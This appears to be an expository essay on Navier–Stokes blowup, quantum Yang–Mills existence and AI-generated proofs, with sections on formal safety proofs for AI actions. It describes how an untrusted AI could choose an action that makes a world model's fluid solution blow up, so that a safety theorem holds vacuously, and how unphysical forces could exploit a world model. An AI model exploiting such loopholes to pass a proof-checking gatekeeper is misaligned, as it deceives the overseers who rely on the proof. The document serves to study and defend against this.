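The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid. The left-hand side is the parcel's acceleration, which has two parts because the velocity at a fixed point can change (∂u/∂t) and because the parcel moves to places where the velocity is different ((u · ∇)u). The right-hand side adds up the forces per unit mass. The term νΔu, where ν is the viscosity, is friction between neighbouring parcels, which evens out differences in velocity. The term −∇p pushes fluid from high pressure towards low (p here is the pressure divided by the density), and f is any external force, such as gravity. The second equation makes the fluid incompressible, so as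 much fluid enters any region as leaves it. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations for a frictionless fluid.

The term (u · ∇)u can concentrate motion into ever smaller and faster structures, while viscosity spreads it out. In three dimensions, a limit on the energy doesn't determine which effect dominates. Any unforced flow can be rescaled to be λ times smaller and λ times faster, and the result satisfies the same equations with only 1/λ of the original energy. Even a small amount of energy therefore allows any speed in a small enough region. In two dimensions, the rescaled flow has the same energy as the original, and the problem is much easier.

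Charles Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, written for the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000, summarized what was known. In two dimensions, Olga Ladyzhenskaya had proved that smooth flows stay smooth forever. (This requires a reasonably regular force. *Finite-time blow-up for the forced 2D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) gives examples of rough forces that cause a blowup even in two dimensions.) In three dimensions, mathematicians had proved the same only for small initial velocities. For larger ones, they could guarantee a smooth solution for a short time that depends on the initial flow. They also knew that a smooth solution can end only if the speed grows without bound.

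In 1934 Jean Leray obtained three-dimensional solutions that exist for all time by relaxing what counts as a solution. A *weak solution* has to satisfy the equations only after one multiplies them by a smooth test function and integrates over space and time. Integration by parts moves the derivatives from u to the test function, so u itself need not be smooth. Leray could not show that his solutions are smooth or unique. Luis Caffarelli, Robert Kohn and Louis Nirenberg later proved that a suitable weak solution has too few singular points to form a curve in spacetime, so a singular point cannot persist through any interval of time.

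### The four statements of the Clay problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements.

| Statement | Space | External force | What one has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | Every smooth initial flow has a smooth solution for all time |
| B | Periodic | None | The same |
| C | Unbounded | Any smooth force | Some initial flow and force have no smooth solution for all time |
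| D | Periodic | Any smooth force | The same |

In A and C, the initial velocity and the force must fade rapidly at large distances, and the kinetic energy of the solution must stay bounded. In B and D, the flow repeats in every direction. Fefferman wanted to give solvers some leeway, so C is not the opposite of A. A fluid might always stay smooth without an external force even though a suitable force could make it blow up.

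### How the forced blowup works

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof of C and D produced by an internal AI system. The paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, proves that, for every positive viscosity, some smooth force makes a fluid initially at rest blow up at time t = 1. The force is zero outside a bounded region and a bounded period. The flow is smooth until t = 1, and its kinetic energy stays below a fixed limit, but its top speed grows without limit as t approaches 1.

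The construction begins with the flow and works out the force afterwards. Any incompressible flow satisfies the equations if f is defined as whatever is left over when the flow is put into them. The difficulty is finding a flow that reaches infinite speed while f and all its derivatives stay finite. Individual terms in the equations become infinite, so they have to cancel almost perfectly.

OpenAI's flow has a vortex at its centre. Fluid spirals in towards a vertical axis and escapes along it, upwards and downwards. As the fluid moves inwards, it carries its angular momentum to a smaller radius and spins faster, although viscosity removes some of that angular momentum. Let τ = 1 − t be the time remaining. The radius of the vortex shrinks like τ^(1/2), its height shrinks like τ^(1/2 − h), and its speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. When the remaining time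 falls by a factor of a million, the vortex becomes about a thousand times narrower and slightly more than a thousand times faster. Its kinetic energy is proportional to τ^(1/2 − 3h) and falls to zero, because its volume shrinks faster than the square of its speed grows.

Far from the axis, the fluid circles more slowly at greater distances and needs no external force. In a ring between the vortex and this outer region, however, the two flows don't match, and joining them would take an external force that becomes infinite at t = 1. The proof instead has the fluid supply this force through a ripple in the ring, started by an exponentially small push. Neighbouring layers of the background flow move at different speeds, and the ripple grows by drawing energy from this difference. Fluid that moves outwards with extra spin and fluid that moves inwards with too little both carry angular momentum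 outwards, so the ripple transports momentum even though its average velocity is zero.

Two families of ripples carry angular and vertical momentum in different proportions, and together they supply what the background flow lacks. The background flow shortens each ripple's wavelength until viscosity damps it out, and finer ripples replace the damped ones as the singular time approaches. Further corrections remove the remaining infinite terms, leaving the smooth force f.

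Raising a fluid's viscosity does not remove the possibility of blowup, because rescaling a solution for one viscosity gives a solution for any other viscosity with the same blowup time. *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) notes that this rescaling does not change any local Reynolds number (speed times length divided by viscosity).

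### The Lean check and the earlier work

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once and reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that the formalization is public and anyone can rerun the check. Readers still have to confirm that the Lean theorem faithfully states C, but that is much less work than refereeing a 166-page paper. Other mathematicians have reworked the argument in two papers. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) constructs the background flow, and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) adds the ripples.

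The strategy of forcing a blowup comes from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whom OpenAI's paper does not mention in its survey of previous work. The mathematician Terence Tao explains their method in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (2026). Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa build a flow in stages, each time adding a small ripple much finer than anything already in the flow. The existing flow amplifies the ripple until the ripple dominates and amplifies the next one. The stages come faster and faster, so infinitely many fit in before the blowup.

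Their forces were not smooth. According to *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), their force for the Euler equations had fewer than one and a half derivatives (the count can be fractional). Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used AI to extend the method to fully smooth forces for the Euler equations. They released their result, also checked in Lean, on 7 September, a day before OpenAI's announcement.

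OpenAI's proof also uses a large flow to amplify ripples started by a tiny force. But its vortex depends on the momentum the ripples carry, whereas in the method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, as Tao (2026) describes it in a shorter post, the fine ripples hardly affect the coarser flow. OpenAI started its project after hearing a rumour that turned out to concern Alpöge and Buckmaster. It denies having seen their work before its release. It considered it unlikely that data derived from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, but could not rule it out.

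On the same day, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* proved that a frictionless fluid can blow up without any force. Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou had previously proved this for a frictionless fluid inside a cylinder with a solid wall.

### Does the force matter?

Many mathematicians felt that OpenAI had answered the less interesting question. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett quotes the Chicago mathematician Luis Silvestre, who accepted that OpenAI had settled the Clay problem but said that "the most important problem is unsolved". For him, that problem is whether a fluid can blow up without an external force. Córdoba replied that some external force acts on every known fluid, so including one "makes complete sense".

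Córdoba is right that real fluids are never free of forces, but gravity, the most familiar one, cannot do what OpenAI's force does. Gravity is the gradient of a potential, so in a fluid at rest the pressure adjusts to balance it, and nothing moves. A force that makes a fluid blow up from rest has to stir it, and OpenAI's force has to do so in a very particular way.

*Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) made this precise. Its theorem covers any flow that shares two properties with OpenAI's. First, the flow's average around the axis grows no faster than OpenAI's, with similar limits on its derivatives. Second, the flow is perfectly symmetric about the axis in a region around the centre that may shrink as the blowup approaches. If the force and its first two derivatives also stay bounded, the flow can blow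 up only if the force is not *real analytic*. A real analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point, so its values in one small region determine it everywhere. The zero function is real analytic, so these flows cannot blow up without a force.

The proof first rules out the ripples. If the force is analytic in space, so is the velocity at each moment before the blowup, and an analytic flow that is symmetric near the axis must be symmetric everywhere. Constantin and colleagues then zoom in on the supposed singular point and show that a symmetric flow within these growth limits stays smooth. The theorem does not apply to OpenAI's force because that force contains pieces that are exactly zero outside small regions, and no nonzero analytic function has that property.

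Howlett reported that the force could therefore never be removed from OpenAI's method. This is true of constructions with the two properties, but the theorem did not rule out other ways of producing an unforced blowup.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, proved that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any force. Tao (2026) outlines the strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge and Buckmaster computed an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. The proof comes with a Lean formalization. When Faisal (2026) wrote about the 79-page paper the next day in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, they had not yet released the numerical calculation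 it relies on. Their result answers Silvestre's question and shows that viscosity alone does not always keep an unforced fluid smooth.

### What a safety proof has to do instead

Suppose the chemical tank holds a stirred liquid, and an AI has to prove that the pressure stays below 10 bar on every trajectory for the next hour. If the world model counts only smooth solutions that last the full hour as trajectories, an action that makes the solution blow up after five minutes has no trajectories, so the theorem holds trivially. An untrusted AI could search for such an action. The gatekeeper must therefore require proof that solutions exist for the whole hour as well as proof that they are safe.

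One way to provide this is to prove that the particular flow stays smooth. Showing that its speed stays below some limit is enough, because a blowup requires infinite speed. The general short-time theorems are of little use here because they guarantee smoothness only for a time proportional to ν/U², where U is the top speed at the start. For water moving at one metre per second, that ratio is a millionth of a second. The theorems for small velocities are more promising for slow flow through narrow channels or for very viscous liquids, though applying them to a real tank also requires versions that allow for walls.

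For other flows, one can compute an approximate solution and prove that a smooth exact solution stays close to it. Alpöge and Buckmaster used the same approach for the opposite purpose, to prove a blowup. Proofs of smoothness will probably work best for calm flows or short periods, because errors grow quickly in turbulence.

Weak solutions avoid the existence problem. *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean* contains machine-checked proofs that they exist for all time, in both unbounded and periodic space, using only Lean's standard axioms. However, the same starting state may lead to several weak solutions, and a safety proof has to cover all of them. Dallas Albritton, Elia Brué and Maria Colombo constructed two different Leray solutions that start from rest under the same force, although that force is singular at the start.

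The exact definition of a solution matters. Leray's solutions obey an energy inequality, which prevents the fluid from gaining more energy than the force puts in. *Instantaneous Type I blow-up and non-uniqueness of smooth solutions* (Cheskidov, Dai and Palasek, 2025) showed that without such a condition, any smooth initial flow has a solution that becomes infinite at one instant and is smooth at all other times. Still water is a smooth initial flow, so a model that admits these solutions allows it to suddenly start moving without a cause, like the mass on Norton's dome. The energy inequality excludes this, because every Leray solution agrees with the smooth solution for as long as the smooth one lasts.

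The energy inequality also guarantees that a fluid that starts with little energy and receives little more will never have much, even if a blowup makes its speed infinite at some point. A proof that the liquid's total kinetic energy stays within a specified limit could therefore use weak solutions. A proof that limits the pressure at one spot on the wall would need more than the energy inequality, because a small amount of energy can produce enormous speeds and pressures in a tiny region.

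A third option is to give the model a smallest length. Describing the flow by a finite number of waves and dropping all finer detail turns the equations into a finite system that Picard–Lindelöf covers. With a standard choice of truncation, the energy bound keeps the state within a limited region, so the solution lasts for all time. The proof must then allow for the effect of the missing detail on the real liquid, and nobody has a general bound on that effect in turbulent flow. Still, this option is the closest to the physics, since a real liquid consists of molecules and has no finer structure.

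### Whether an adversary could produce the force

Engineers have shown little concern. In *What does OpenAI’s blockbuster mathematics proof mean for the real world?*, Kovac asked how the result affects engineering. Justin Beroz, who runs a company that specializes in turbulence, answered "not much". Florian Schaefer of New York University pointed out that the equations are approximations that engineers trust only within a certain range.

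A rough calculation supports them. In OpenAI's vortex, speed times radius is about equal to the viscosity, apart from a slowly growing factor and constants that the paper leaves unspecified. If those constants are close to 1, the vortex reaches the speed of sound in water when its radius is about 0.7 nanometres, the width of two or three water molecules. If they are larger, that radius is larger too. In either case, the water stops behaving like an incompressible, continuous fluid long before the speed becomes infinite. An attacker would also have to apply a different force at every point inside the liquid, in patterns finer than the vortex, which no pump, magnet or sound source comes close to doing.

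An attack on the world model is more plausible, because the model may allow a force that nobody could apply. Limiting the force's overall strength does not rule this out if strength is measured as root-mean-square size added up over time. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, proved that by this measure, forces that blow up a fluid at rest lie arbitrarily close to every smooth force, including zero. They shrink OpenAI's blowup and insert the copy into another flow. A copy λ times smaller needs a peak force λ³ times stronger, but the force acts in so small a region and for so short a time that its total still falls.

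The theorem no longer holds if the measure of difference also gives enough weight to how sharply the force varies from place to place. A world model should therefore limit that variation, which the size of the stirrer or pump would justify. It also needs a similar limit on the initial flow, because an unforced fluid can blow up too. Without these limits, a gatekeeper that requires a solution to exist for every force and initial flow in the model would have to reject every action, including leaving the tank alone. The limits alone don't prove that the flow stays smooth.

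## Quantum field theory and the existence of Yang–Mills theory

Quantum field theory combines quantum mechanics with special relativity, and physicists need it wherever particles appear or disappear. Its best-tested version, the Standard Model, describes every known elementary particle and every force except gravity. Its prediction for the strength of the electron's magnetism agrees with measurement to about one part in a trillion. Yet for decades nobody could prove that any theory of this kind exists once its fields interact in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). The difficulty was defining the theory at all, whereas the equations for a fluid are clear and the open question was how long their solutions last. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that one central example, Yang–Mills theory without matter, exists. The full Standard Model still lacks such a proof, as does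 any quantum theory of gravity.

### Predictions from a divergent series

A *free* field, which has no interactions, splits into waves that behave like separate oscillators, and mathematicians can define it exactly. An interaction couples these oscillators, and in realistic theories nobody can solve the resulting equations exactly. Physicists therefore use perturbation theory, which starts from the free field and adds corrections in powers of a number that measures the interaction's strength (about 1/137 for electromagnetism).

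An integral over a single variable shows how this works:

Z(g) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ e^(−x²/2 − gx⁴) dx.

Here x stands in for the field, x²/2 for its free part and gx⁴ for its interaction. Expanding in powers of g and integrating each term gives

1 − 3g + 52.5g² − 1732.5g³ + …

If g is 0.01, the terms up to g³ add up to 0.9735, close to the true value of about 0.9740. The terms shrink until g⁷, where they reach about 0.0004, and then grow. The g²⁰ term is about 3, and the g³⁰ term is more than two million. The series has no finite sum, but adding only the early terms gives a useful approximation.

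Freeman Dyson argued in 1952 that the series of quantum electrodynamics (QED), the quantum theory of electrons and light, diverges too. A power series that converges for some positive value of its variable also converges for small negative values. In QED the variable is the square of the electron's charge. If it were negative, like charges would attract, and empty space could release unlimited energy by producing electrons and positrons that gather in separate clumps. No sensible theory should exist for such values, so physicists don't expect the series to converge. They have computed five terms for the electron's magnetism, and by a rough estimate, the terms would keep shrinking until about the hundredth.

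A divergent series can still support a proof. In the example above, we can prove that the error is always smaller than the first omitted term because the integral has a definite value even though the series diverges. In QED, nobody has defined the exact number that the series approximates, so there is no defined error to bound. The most accurately tested theories could remain the least rigorous because the interaction is weak enough for a few terms to match experiment, whether or not an exact theory exists.

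Perturbation theory also misses some effects. The function e^(−1/g) and all its derivatives vanish as g shrinks to zero, so an effect of that size contributes nothing to any term of the series. Most of the proton's mass comes from the motion and interactions of the quarks and gluons inside it, and Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026) cites this mass as a case where perturbation theory is not a useful guide.

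### Renormalization

When physicists first computed the terms of the QED series, most terms came out infinite, because each adds up contributions from waves of every length, however short. To fix this, physicists start by ignoring all waves above a cutoff energy Λ. Every term is then finite but depends on Λ. Renormalization removes this dependence by expressing the predictions through measured quantities.

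Take the simplest interacting theory, a scalar field φ (one number at each point) with an interaction proportional to φ⁴. Let λ₀ be the strength of the interaction in the equations, and λ(E) the strength that an experiment at energy E measures. To a first approximation,

1/λ(E) = 1/λ₀ + (3/16π²) ln(Λ/E).

Each time one raises Λ, one readjusts λ₀ to keep λ(E) at its measured value, and does the same for the mass. The other predictions then approach finite limits. In the 1950s and 1960s, Nikolay Bogoliubov, Klaus Hepp and others proved that in theories like this one, a fixed number of such adjustments makes every term finite. Renormalization is therefore rigorous term by term, but it doesn't provide a value for the whole series.

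Kenneth Wilson later explained why the procedure succeeds. Waves far too short to observe affect ordinary experiments only through a few numbers, such as masses and charges, plus corrections that shrink as a power of E/Λ. Physicists can therefore measure those numbers and ignore whatever happens at the shortest distances. This made the missing existence proofs seem less pressing. According to the physics blog post *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026), most physicists didn't know enough mathematics to work on the proofs, most mathematicians didn't know enough physics, and the subject looked like a poor basis for a career.

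### What the field axioms require

An existence proof needs a list of properties that the object must have. Arthur Wightman and Lars Gårding wrote such a list in the 1950s. Under the *Wightman axioms*, the states of the theory form a Hilbert space, the kind of space that contains wavefunctions, so probabilities are never negative. Rotations, shifts and changes of velocity act on the states as special relativity prescribes and leave all probabilities unchanged. No observer finds a state with negative energy, and exactly one state, the vacuum, looks the same to every observer. A field at a single point is too irregular to be an operator, so the axioms deal only with averages of the field over small regions of spacetime. If no light signal can pass between two regions, measurements in one must not influence measurements in the other. Finally, applying the fields to the vacuum must be enough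 to approximate any state as closely as desired.

In the 1970s Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader gave a second list, the *Osterwalder–Schrader axioms*, for a version of the theory with imaginary time. Replacing t by −iτ removes the minus sign that distinguishes time from space in relativity. Spacetime becomes an ordinary four-dimensional space, and a quantum scalar field becomes a random one, with a probability distribution much like the integrand of Z(g). The axioms concern averages such as ⟨φ(x)φ(y)⟩, the mean product of the field's values at two points. These averages must not grow too fast, and they must not change when the whole space is rotated or shifted or when the points are reordered. The field's values at groups of points very far apart must be statistically independent.

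The least obvious requirement is *reflection positivity*. Let F be any expression built from the field at positive τ, and let ΘF be the complex conjugate of its mirror image at negative τ. Then

⟨(ΘF) F⟩ ≥ 0.

When one converts the theory back to real time, this number becomes the squared length of a quantum state, so it must not be negative. Osterwalder and Schrader proved that any theory satisfying their axioms yields one that satisfies Wightman's. This helped a great deal, because probability distributions are usually easier to construct than operators.

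Both lists of axioms describe what quantum field theories have in common, but do not specify a particular one. For example, the free field satisfies all the axioms (this has been checked in Lean), even though it has no interactions.

### Interacting fields in two, three and four dimensions

Constructive field theory is the search for interacting examples. The usual method is to confine the field to a box and impose a cutoff, which leaves an ordinary integral over finitely many variables. One then has to find bounds that hold for every cutoff and box size, and show that the averages approach a limit that satisfies the axioms.

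In two spacetime dimensions, the φ⁴ theory needs only mild adjustments as the cutoff is removed. By the mid-1970s James Glimm, Arthur Jaffe and Thomas Spencer had shown that it satisfies the Wightman axioms and, when the interaction is weak, has a mass gap. This means that every state other than the vacuum has at least some fixed positive energy. In three dimensions, the mass needs a further infinite adjustment. Glimm and Jaffe proved in 1973 that the energy is still bounded below, and by 1976 two other teams had completed the construction for weak interactions.

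The method fails for the same theory in four dimensions, and the formula for λ(E) suggests why. The strength λ₀ cannot be negative, because otherwise the field could release energy without limit. So 1/λ(E) is at least (3/16π²) ln(Λ/E). This bound grows without limit as Λ rises, so λ(E) must fall to zero. The continuum limit would be a theory without interactions, which physicists call *trivial*.

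The formula comes from perturbation theory and proves nothing by itself. Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin supplied a proof in 2021. They started from the φ⁴ theory on a four-dimensional grid and studied

U₄ = ⟨φ(x)φ(y)φ(z)φ(w)⟩ − ⟨φ(x)φ(y)⟩⟨φ(z)φ(w)⟩ − ⟨φ(x)φ(z)⟩⟨φ(y)φ(w)⟩ − ⟨φ(x)φ(w)⟩⟨φ(y)φ(z)⟩,

which is zero if the field is free. One can bound U₄ by the probability that two random networks on the grid intersect, where one network connects x to y and the other connects z to w. The networks behave roughly like the paths of random walks. In more than four dimensions, two such paths that start far apart usually miss each other, and Aizenman and Jürg Fröhlich had used this to prove triviality there around 1982. Four dimensions is the borderline case. Aizenman and Duminil-Copin showed that if the networks meet at all, they tend to meet many times, at many different scales. The average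 number of meetings stays bounded, so the chance of any meeting must shrink to zero as the grid becomes finer.

Their theorem covers a field with one component. The Higgs field, which gives elementary particles their masses in the Standard Model, has four components and also interacts with other fields, so the theorem does not settle whether it is trivial. Many physicists suspect that a Higgs field on its own would be trivial.

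QED may have the same problem. Its strength α obeys

1/α(E) = 1/α₀ + (2/3π) ln(Λ/E)

if electrons are the only charged particles. To obtain the measured value of 1/137 at low energies, α₀ must increase with Λ, and it becomes infinite when Λ is about 10²⁸⁰ times the rest energy of the electron. The formula stops being reliable well before that, so nobody knows whether QED without a cutoff exists. No experiment depends on the answer. Gravity should become as important as the other forces at about 10²² times the electron's rest energy, and QED would need replacing there anyway. A theory that keeps its cutoff can serve as a definition in its own right.

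### Yang–Mills theory and the Clay problem

Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published their theory in 1954. It generalizes Maxwell's electromagnetism by replacing the numbers that make up the electromagnetic potential with matrices A. The field strength is

F_μν = ∂_μA_ν − ∂_νA_μ + [A_μ, A_ν],

where μ and ν label the directions of spacetime and [A_μ, A_ν] means A_μA_ν − A_νA_μ. For numbers this last term is zero, and Maxwell's field is all that remains. For matrices it generally isn't, and the field then acts as a source of itself. The matrices come from a *gauge group*, which for the strong nuclear force is SU(3). The particles of that field are gluons, and adding quarks gives quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force. "Pure" Yang–Mills theory has gluons only.

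Because the field acts on itself, its strength g changes with energy in the opposite way to the charge in QED. For the group SU(N),

1/g²(E) = 1/g₀² − (11N/24π²) ln(Λ/E).

g₀ must shrink as Λ rises to keep g(E) at its measured value, so the theory approaches a free one at the shortest distances. David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer discovered this *asymptotic freedom* in 1973. It was the main reason to expect that Yang–Mills theory has an interacting continuum limit. Mathematicians supported that expectation in the mid-1980s by constructing the Gross–Neveu model, a simpler asymptotically free theory in two dimensions.

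Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* sets out the problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. A solution must prove that, for every compact simple gauge group, a nontrivial quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions, satisfies axioms at least as strong as those of Wightman or of Osterwalder and Schrader, and has a mass gap.

The mass gap matters because gluons appear to be massless. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) recounts a 2019 interview in which Yang recalled that his and Mills's calculation implied massless charged particles, which nobody had ever seen. Wolfgang Pauli had found a similar theory earlier but, for that reason, did not publish it. A mass gap would resolve the conflict, since it would mean that gluons never appear alone and every state they form has an energy of at least Δ. Correlations between distant points would then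 fall off like e^(−Δr), where r is the distance in suitable units, which would explain why the strong force has a short range. In computer simulations, the lightest state of pure Yang–Mills theory has 1.5 to 2 times the mass of the proton.

Perturbation theory cannot produce the gap Δ. Up to more slowly varying factors, Δ should be proportional to Λe^(−24π²/(11Ng₀²)), which, like e^(−1/g), is zero at every order of an expansion in powers of the coupling.

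### Starting from a lattice

The best-known way to construct the theory starts with a lattice, or grid, of points. In 1974 Wilson placed a matrix from the gauge group on each link between neighbouring points and assigned each arrangement a probability that depends on the products of matrices around the lattice's smallest squares. On a finite lattice, the resulting theory is exactly defined and satisfies reflection positivity. The hard part is proving that the averages approach a limit as the spacing shrinks to zero and the coupling g₀ is reduced at the rate given by asymptotic freedom.

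Mathematicians can prove a mass gap on the lattice when g₀ is large. The Lean library *lgt* contains a complete machine-checked proof, finished in May 2026, for the gauge groups U(n) in two or more dimensions. But the continuum limit requires g₀ to approach zero, where that proof does not apply.

Tadeusz Bałaban went furthest towards the continuum limit in the twentieth century. In a series of papers in the 1980s, he averaged the lattice field over small blocks, then averaged the result over larger blocks, and so on up to the scale of interest. He showed that, in a finite volume, the total weight of all arrangements stays within fixed bounds however fine the original lattice is. Constructing the theory still required proving that the averages of observable quantities converge, and then removing the restriction to a finite volume.

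### The AI proof and its review

OpenAI announced its existence proof on 26 October 2026. When 4gravitons wrote about it in early November, OpenAI had said little about how its AI found the proof beyond giving a rough timeline. Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge were using AI on the same problem, and according to that timeline, OpenAI had its result before they posted their unfinished work. The written proof is 1,147 pages long (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*) and comes with a Lean formalization.

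Before publishing the proof, OpenAI approached Gross, who assembled a committee with Jaffe, Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. The five decided to check the material before releasing it, while mathematicians pressed them to publish sooner. Lean had already verified the steps, so the committee concentrated on the meaning of the theorem's statement. Their second statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 3 November 2026), describes checking that the Lean definitions match the standard ones and that the formal and written versions agree. Formalizers have little to build on in this area. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the text of a November lecture, says that Lean does not yet have a definition of a quantum field theory.

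The review found that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory, as Douglas and colleagues reported in their fourth statement, of 25 November. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them, so the existence half of the problem is proved.

A formal theorem about a quantum field theory can easily fail to describe the intended theory. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a separate project formalizing the prize problems, lists the faults in its own Yang–Mills statement. The statement omits the bracket [A_μ, A_ν], stores the potential and the field strength as unrelated data, and allows any group to serve as the group of spacetime symmetries, so a two-dimensional toy model satisfies it. A faithful statement also needs the conditions in Jaffe and Witten's description, which requires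 field operators corresponding to expressions built from the field strength F. The correlations of these operators at short distances must match the predictions of asymptotic freedom. A free field satisfies the axioms but would not match those predictions.

A computer had checked the proof, but the theorem was still weaker than the result announced. Finding the weakness took people who had spent decades on the subject, including one who had helped write the problem's official description. A gatekeeper at a chemical plant would have no such description to compare with an AI's definition of harm, and might have seconds rather than weeks to decide.

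The committee also found that OpenAI's proof does not properly credit the earlier work its construction is based on. They do not name that work in their fourth statement.

The result has not changed physicists' calculations. Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) describes the proof as confirming something they had taken for granted. Proving the mass gap would be a larger step, and nobody has done it. On 1 December, Antipov's *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* (2026) still called it a million-dollar puzzle.

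### Quarks and the rest of the Standard Model

Besides pure Yang–Mills theory, OpenAI's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, covers the existence of QCD and "completions" of the Standard Model, which are theories that would remain valid at arbitrarily short distances and reproduce the Standard Model at longer ones. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

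On 25 November the committee released all of this remaining material as received, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it already knew about. In early December, Lausson (2026), in *Un théorème « un peu trop faible » au départ*, reported no change in that status. After what happened with the first theorem, it would be unwise to assume that the formal statements about QCD match OpenAI's summary.

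A critic has already objected to the claim about the Standard Model. The construction uses the gauge group SU(5), which combines the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces into one. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a mathematicians' social network, quoted the critic as writing that it "definitely has nothing to do with the Standard Model", because it contains no Higgs field and no *symmetry breaking*, the process that would separate the single force into the three observed in experiments. If that description is accurate, the objection is strong. Combining the forces helps with one obstacle to a continuum limit, because it replaces the part of the Standard Model that behaves like QED with an asymptotically free theory. Leaving out the Higgs field avoids the other, the possible triviality of scalar fields, but a theory without it cannot give particles their observed masses.

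### Left-handed particles on a lattice

The Standard Model is hard to put on a lattice because the weak force acts only on the left-handed versions of matter particles such as electrons and quarks, which physicists call *chiral fermions*. A lattice with spacing a replaces a derivative by a difference between neighbouring points, and for a wave of momentum p this turns p into sin(pa)/a. A massless particle appears wherever this expression is zero, which happens at p = 0 and also at p = π/a. The sine slopes downwards at the second point, so the extra particle has the opposite handedness. In four dimensions there are sixteen particles instead of one, half of them right-handed. Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that no lattice theory meeting a few natural conditions can avoid these partners of opposite handedness.

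Physicists got around the theorem by relaxing one of its conditions. According to *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (2026), Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger built on an idea of David Kaplan's to obtain *overlap fermions*, which keep only the left-handed particles. But their method leaves the phase of a complex number undetermined for each arrangement of the gauge field, and this phase has to vary smoothly and respect the symmetry of the theory. Martin Lüscher found a suitable choice for gauge groups whose elements commute, like that of electromagnetism, but the problem remained unsolved for the full Standard Model for more than 25 years.

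In October 2026 the physicist Nathaniel Craig, a visiting scientist at OpenAI, proposed a solution in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*. He had a strategy but could not prove it worked in every case he needed, and GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the detailed proof. OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice* includes his own account. *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* accepts that his construction is general enough to include the Standard Model.

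Craig calls the result a candidate. It defines the Standard Model on a lattice, but he has yet to establish reflection positivity, and without it nobody can be sure that the theory gives sensible probabilities after the return to real time. He also leaves the continuum limit open. If the QED-like part or the Higgs field turns out to be trivial, an interacting continuum limit may not exist, and the Standard Model would then exist only with a cutoff. He describes the construction as "one of principle, rather than practice", so it doesn't yet offer a way to compute anything.

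### Gravity

Renormalization fails for Einstein's theory of gravity. The strength of gravity grows with the square of the energy, and each further order of perturbation theory produces new kinds of infinity that need new measured numbers to absorb them. This matters little at low energies, because the unknown terms are tiny. The first quantum correction to the gravitational pull between two objects a metre apart is about one part in 10⁷⁰. At very high energies, or near the centre of a black hole, all the terms matter and the theory can't make predictions.

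On 25 November 2026 a Stanford physicist published a paper, with help from GPT-6 Astra, claiming to quantize gravity and compute the entropy of black holes. Oppenheim (2026) replied the next day, in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, that it "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity". The paper turns the quantities of general relativity into quantum operators. The order of the operators affects the result, so one classical theory can lead to several quantum theories that disagree, and nothing guarantees that the chosen one reduces to general relativity for large objects. Oppenheim found that the paper avoids or assumes away the problems that stalled this approach in the 1980s. Gravity is therefore a harder problem than Yang–Mills theory was, because physicists agreed on what quantum Yang–Mills theory should be long before anyone proved that it exists, but they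 have no such agreement about quantum gravity.

### What an existence theorem adds to a safety proof

Pure Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions has been known to exist since October 2026, so a theorem about it can no longer be vacuously true for lack of such a theory. But a world that contains only gluons has no atoms, and therefore no tanks or reactors. A theorem that no reactor in such a world ever melts down would be useless because it would still be vacuously true.

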